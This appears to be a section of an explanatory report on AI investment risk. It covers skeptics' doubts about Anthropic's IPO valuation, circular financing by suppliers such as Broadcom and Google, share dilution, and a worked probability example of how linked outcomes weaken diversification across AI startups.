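Many skeptics accept that AI is useful but object to the price. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found Anthropic's opening valuation "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Hobbs cited doubts about the size of the market and about "moats", meaning whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers.

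Stanford thinks a bubble is likely because prices have risen sharply and investors fear missing out, but he also thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may still be major winners. The *Venture Monitor* explains that both can be true because, even if AI succeeds, "funding a wide field at elevated prices leaves many of those entries exposed". Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures says many investors are backing "the commodity middle", which includes wrappers and other products that are hard to tell apart.

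Skeptics also worry about how much more money the winners will need. Dominguez puts Anthropic's commitments at $437.4 billion, almost four times the roughly $117 billion it expects to keep from its listing and the accompanying share sales to suppliers. Revenue can cover much of the difference if it keeps growing. If it doesn't, the company will have to borrow or issue more shares, and new shares would dilute existing shareholders.

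A third worry is that so many investments depend on a few companies. Silverio argues that the power law is a reason for investors to make many different bets rather than one large one. If everyone thinks OpenAI is the next SpaceX, she asks, "what happens if it's not?" She also warns that funding AI leaves less for biotechnology and other fields that might produce the next great company. The funding figures only partly support this warning, because non-AI funding collapsed after 2021 and has recovered slightly during the AI boom.

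### Money that goes in a circle

Some of the money behind AI startups comes from the companies that sell to them. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but it got back its own money and has in effect traded chips for shares. If the extra sales raise the chip maker's share price, it can afford more deals like this one.

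Anthropic has several such relationships. Broadcom, for example, supplies it with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to rent that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The loans could reach $42 billion at 9% interest, and Anthropic can add the interest to its debt instead of paying it in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic borrowed it all at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

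Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. That protects Google, but if sales are weak, Anthropic could lose the money when it needs it most. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, rent it chips, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

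Suppliers have long lent money to their customers, and this works well if the customers' own sales eventually cover what they owe. But investors can mistake a supplier's money for outside demand. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), seven suppliers bought $26.0 billion of stock at Anthropic's listing. That was 22% of the total raised, so most of the money came from investors who don't sell Anthropic anything. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing is better evidence of real demand than the size of its funding rounds, though some of its customers are startups that pay with venture money.

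### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can agree that most AI startups will lose money and that a few will become enormous. They disagree mainly about how much profit the winners will make and how much of it will go to people who invest at today's prices.

Investors who bought Anthropic shares at $965 billion need the company to be worth about $3.1 trillion to triple their money, after the dilution from its listing. If the stock market valued it at 25 times its yearly profit, Anthropic would have to earn around $125 billion a year. An optimist might expect this because AI can do work that companies now pay people to do. A skeptic might reply that rival models can do the same work, so competition will lower prices and customers will keep most of the savings, as happened with solar panels.

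Revenue per dollar of computing could help settle this. If it keeps rising while developers cut their prices, the cost of running the technology is falling faster than competition is pushing prices down. If it starts falling while sales are still growing, the skeptics are probably right about competition.

The two sides also differ on how much money AI companies will still have to raise. Suppose a company triples in value but issues enough new shares to dilute its owners by 40%. An investor who expected 3x would get only 1.8x. Some of the profit may also go to companies that venture investors don't own, such as chip suppliers and cloud providers.

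### Why linked fortunes weaken diversification

Owning many startups protects a fund best when they succeed or fail for different reasons.

Suppose a fund invests in 20 AI startups, each with a 10% chance of becoming a big winner. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that the fund gets no big winners is 12% (0.9^20). Now suppose the startups all depend on whether businesses keep increasing their spending on AI, which has a 50% chance of happening. Each startup's chance of becoming a big winner is 18% if spending keeps growing and 2% if it doesn't. The average is still 10%, but the chance that the fund gets no big winners rises to about 34%, even if the startups' outcomes are otherwise independent.

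| Result for 20 startups | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of big winners | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no big winner | 12% | 34% |
| Chance of five or more | 4% | 14% |

A fund benefits much less from adding more AI startups when their outcomes are linked. The chance of having no big winner is almost zero with 100 independent startups but still about 7% with 100 linked ones, because a bad year for AI hurts them all. To reduce that risk, the fund would need companies whose success doesn't depend on AI spending.

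Besides sharing customers, many AI startups run on the same few companies' models, rent computers from the same cloud providers and rely on the same investors for their next round. If Amazon, Google and Nvidia stopped investing, even healthy startups could have trouble raising money. Stanford therefore worries less about the money investors would lose if a large model developer failed than about "market-wide losses" if AI itself disappoints.

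A pension fund that owns an index fund and a venture fund full of AI startups may be making much the same bet twice. Limited partners such as pension funds and endowments invest in venture capital partly to own something different from the stock market, but the ten largest companies made up 39.7% of the S&P 500 in November 2025, and several of them depend heavily on AI. In the week that Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq fell 10%, its worst week since the start of the pandemic.

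Some AI companies gain when others lose. If model developers start a price war, their profits fall, but startups that build products on their models pay less. If Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, an investor who owns shares in both loses on one and gains on the other. A fund that doesn't know which AI company will win can protect itself by owning several competitors, but all of them would suffer if customers spent less on AI than investors expected.
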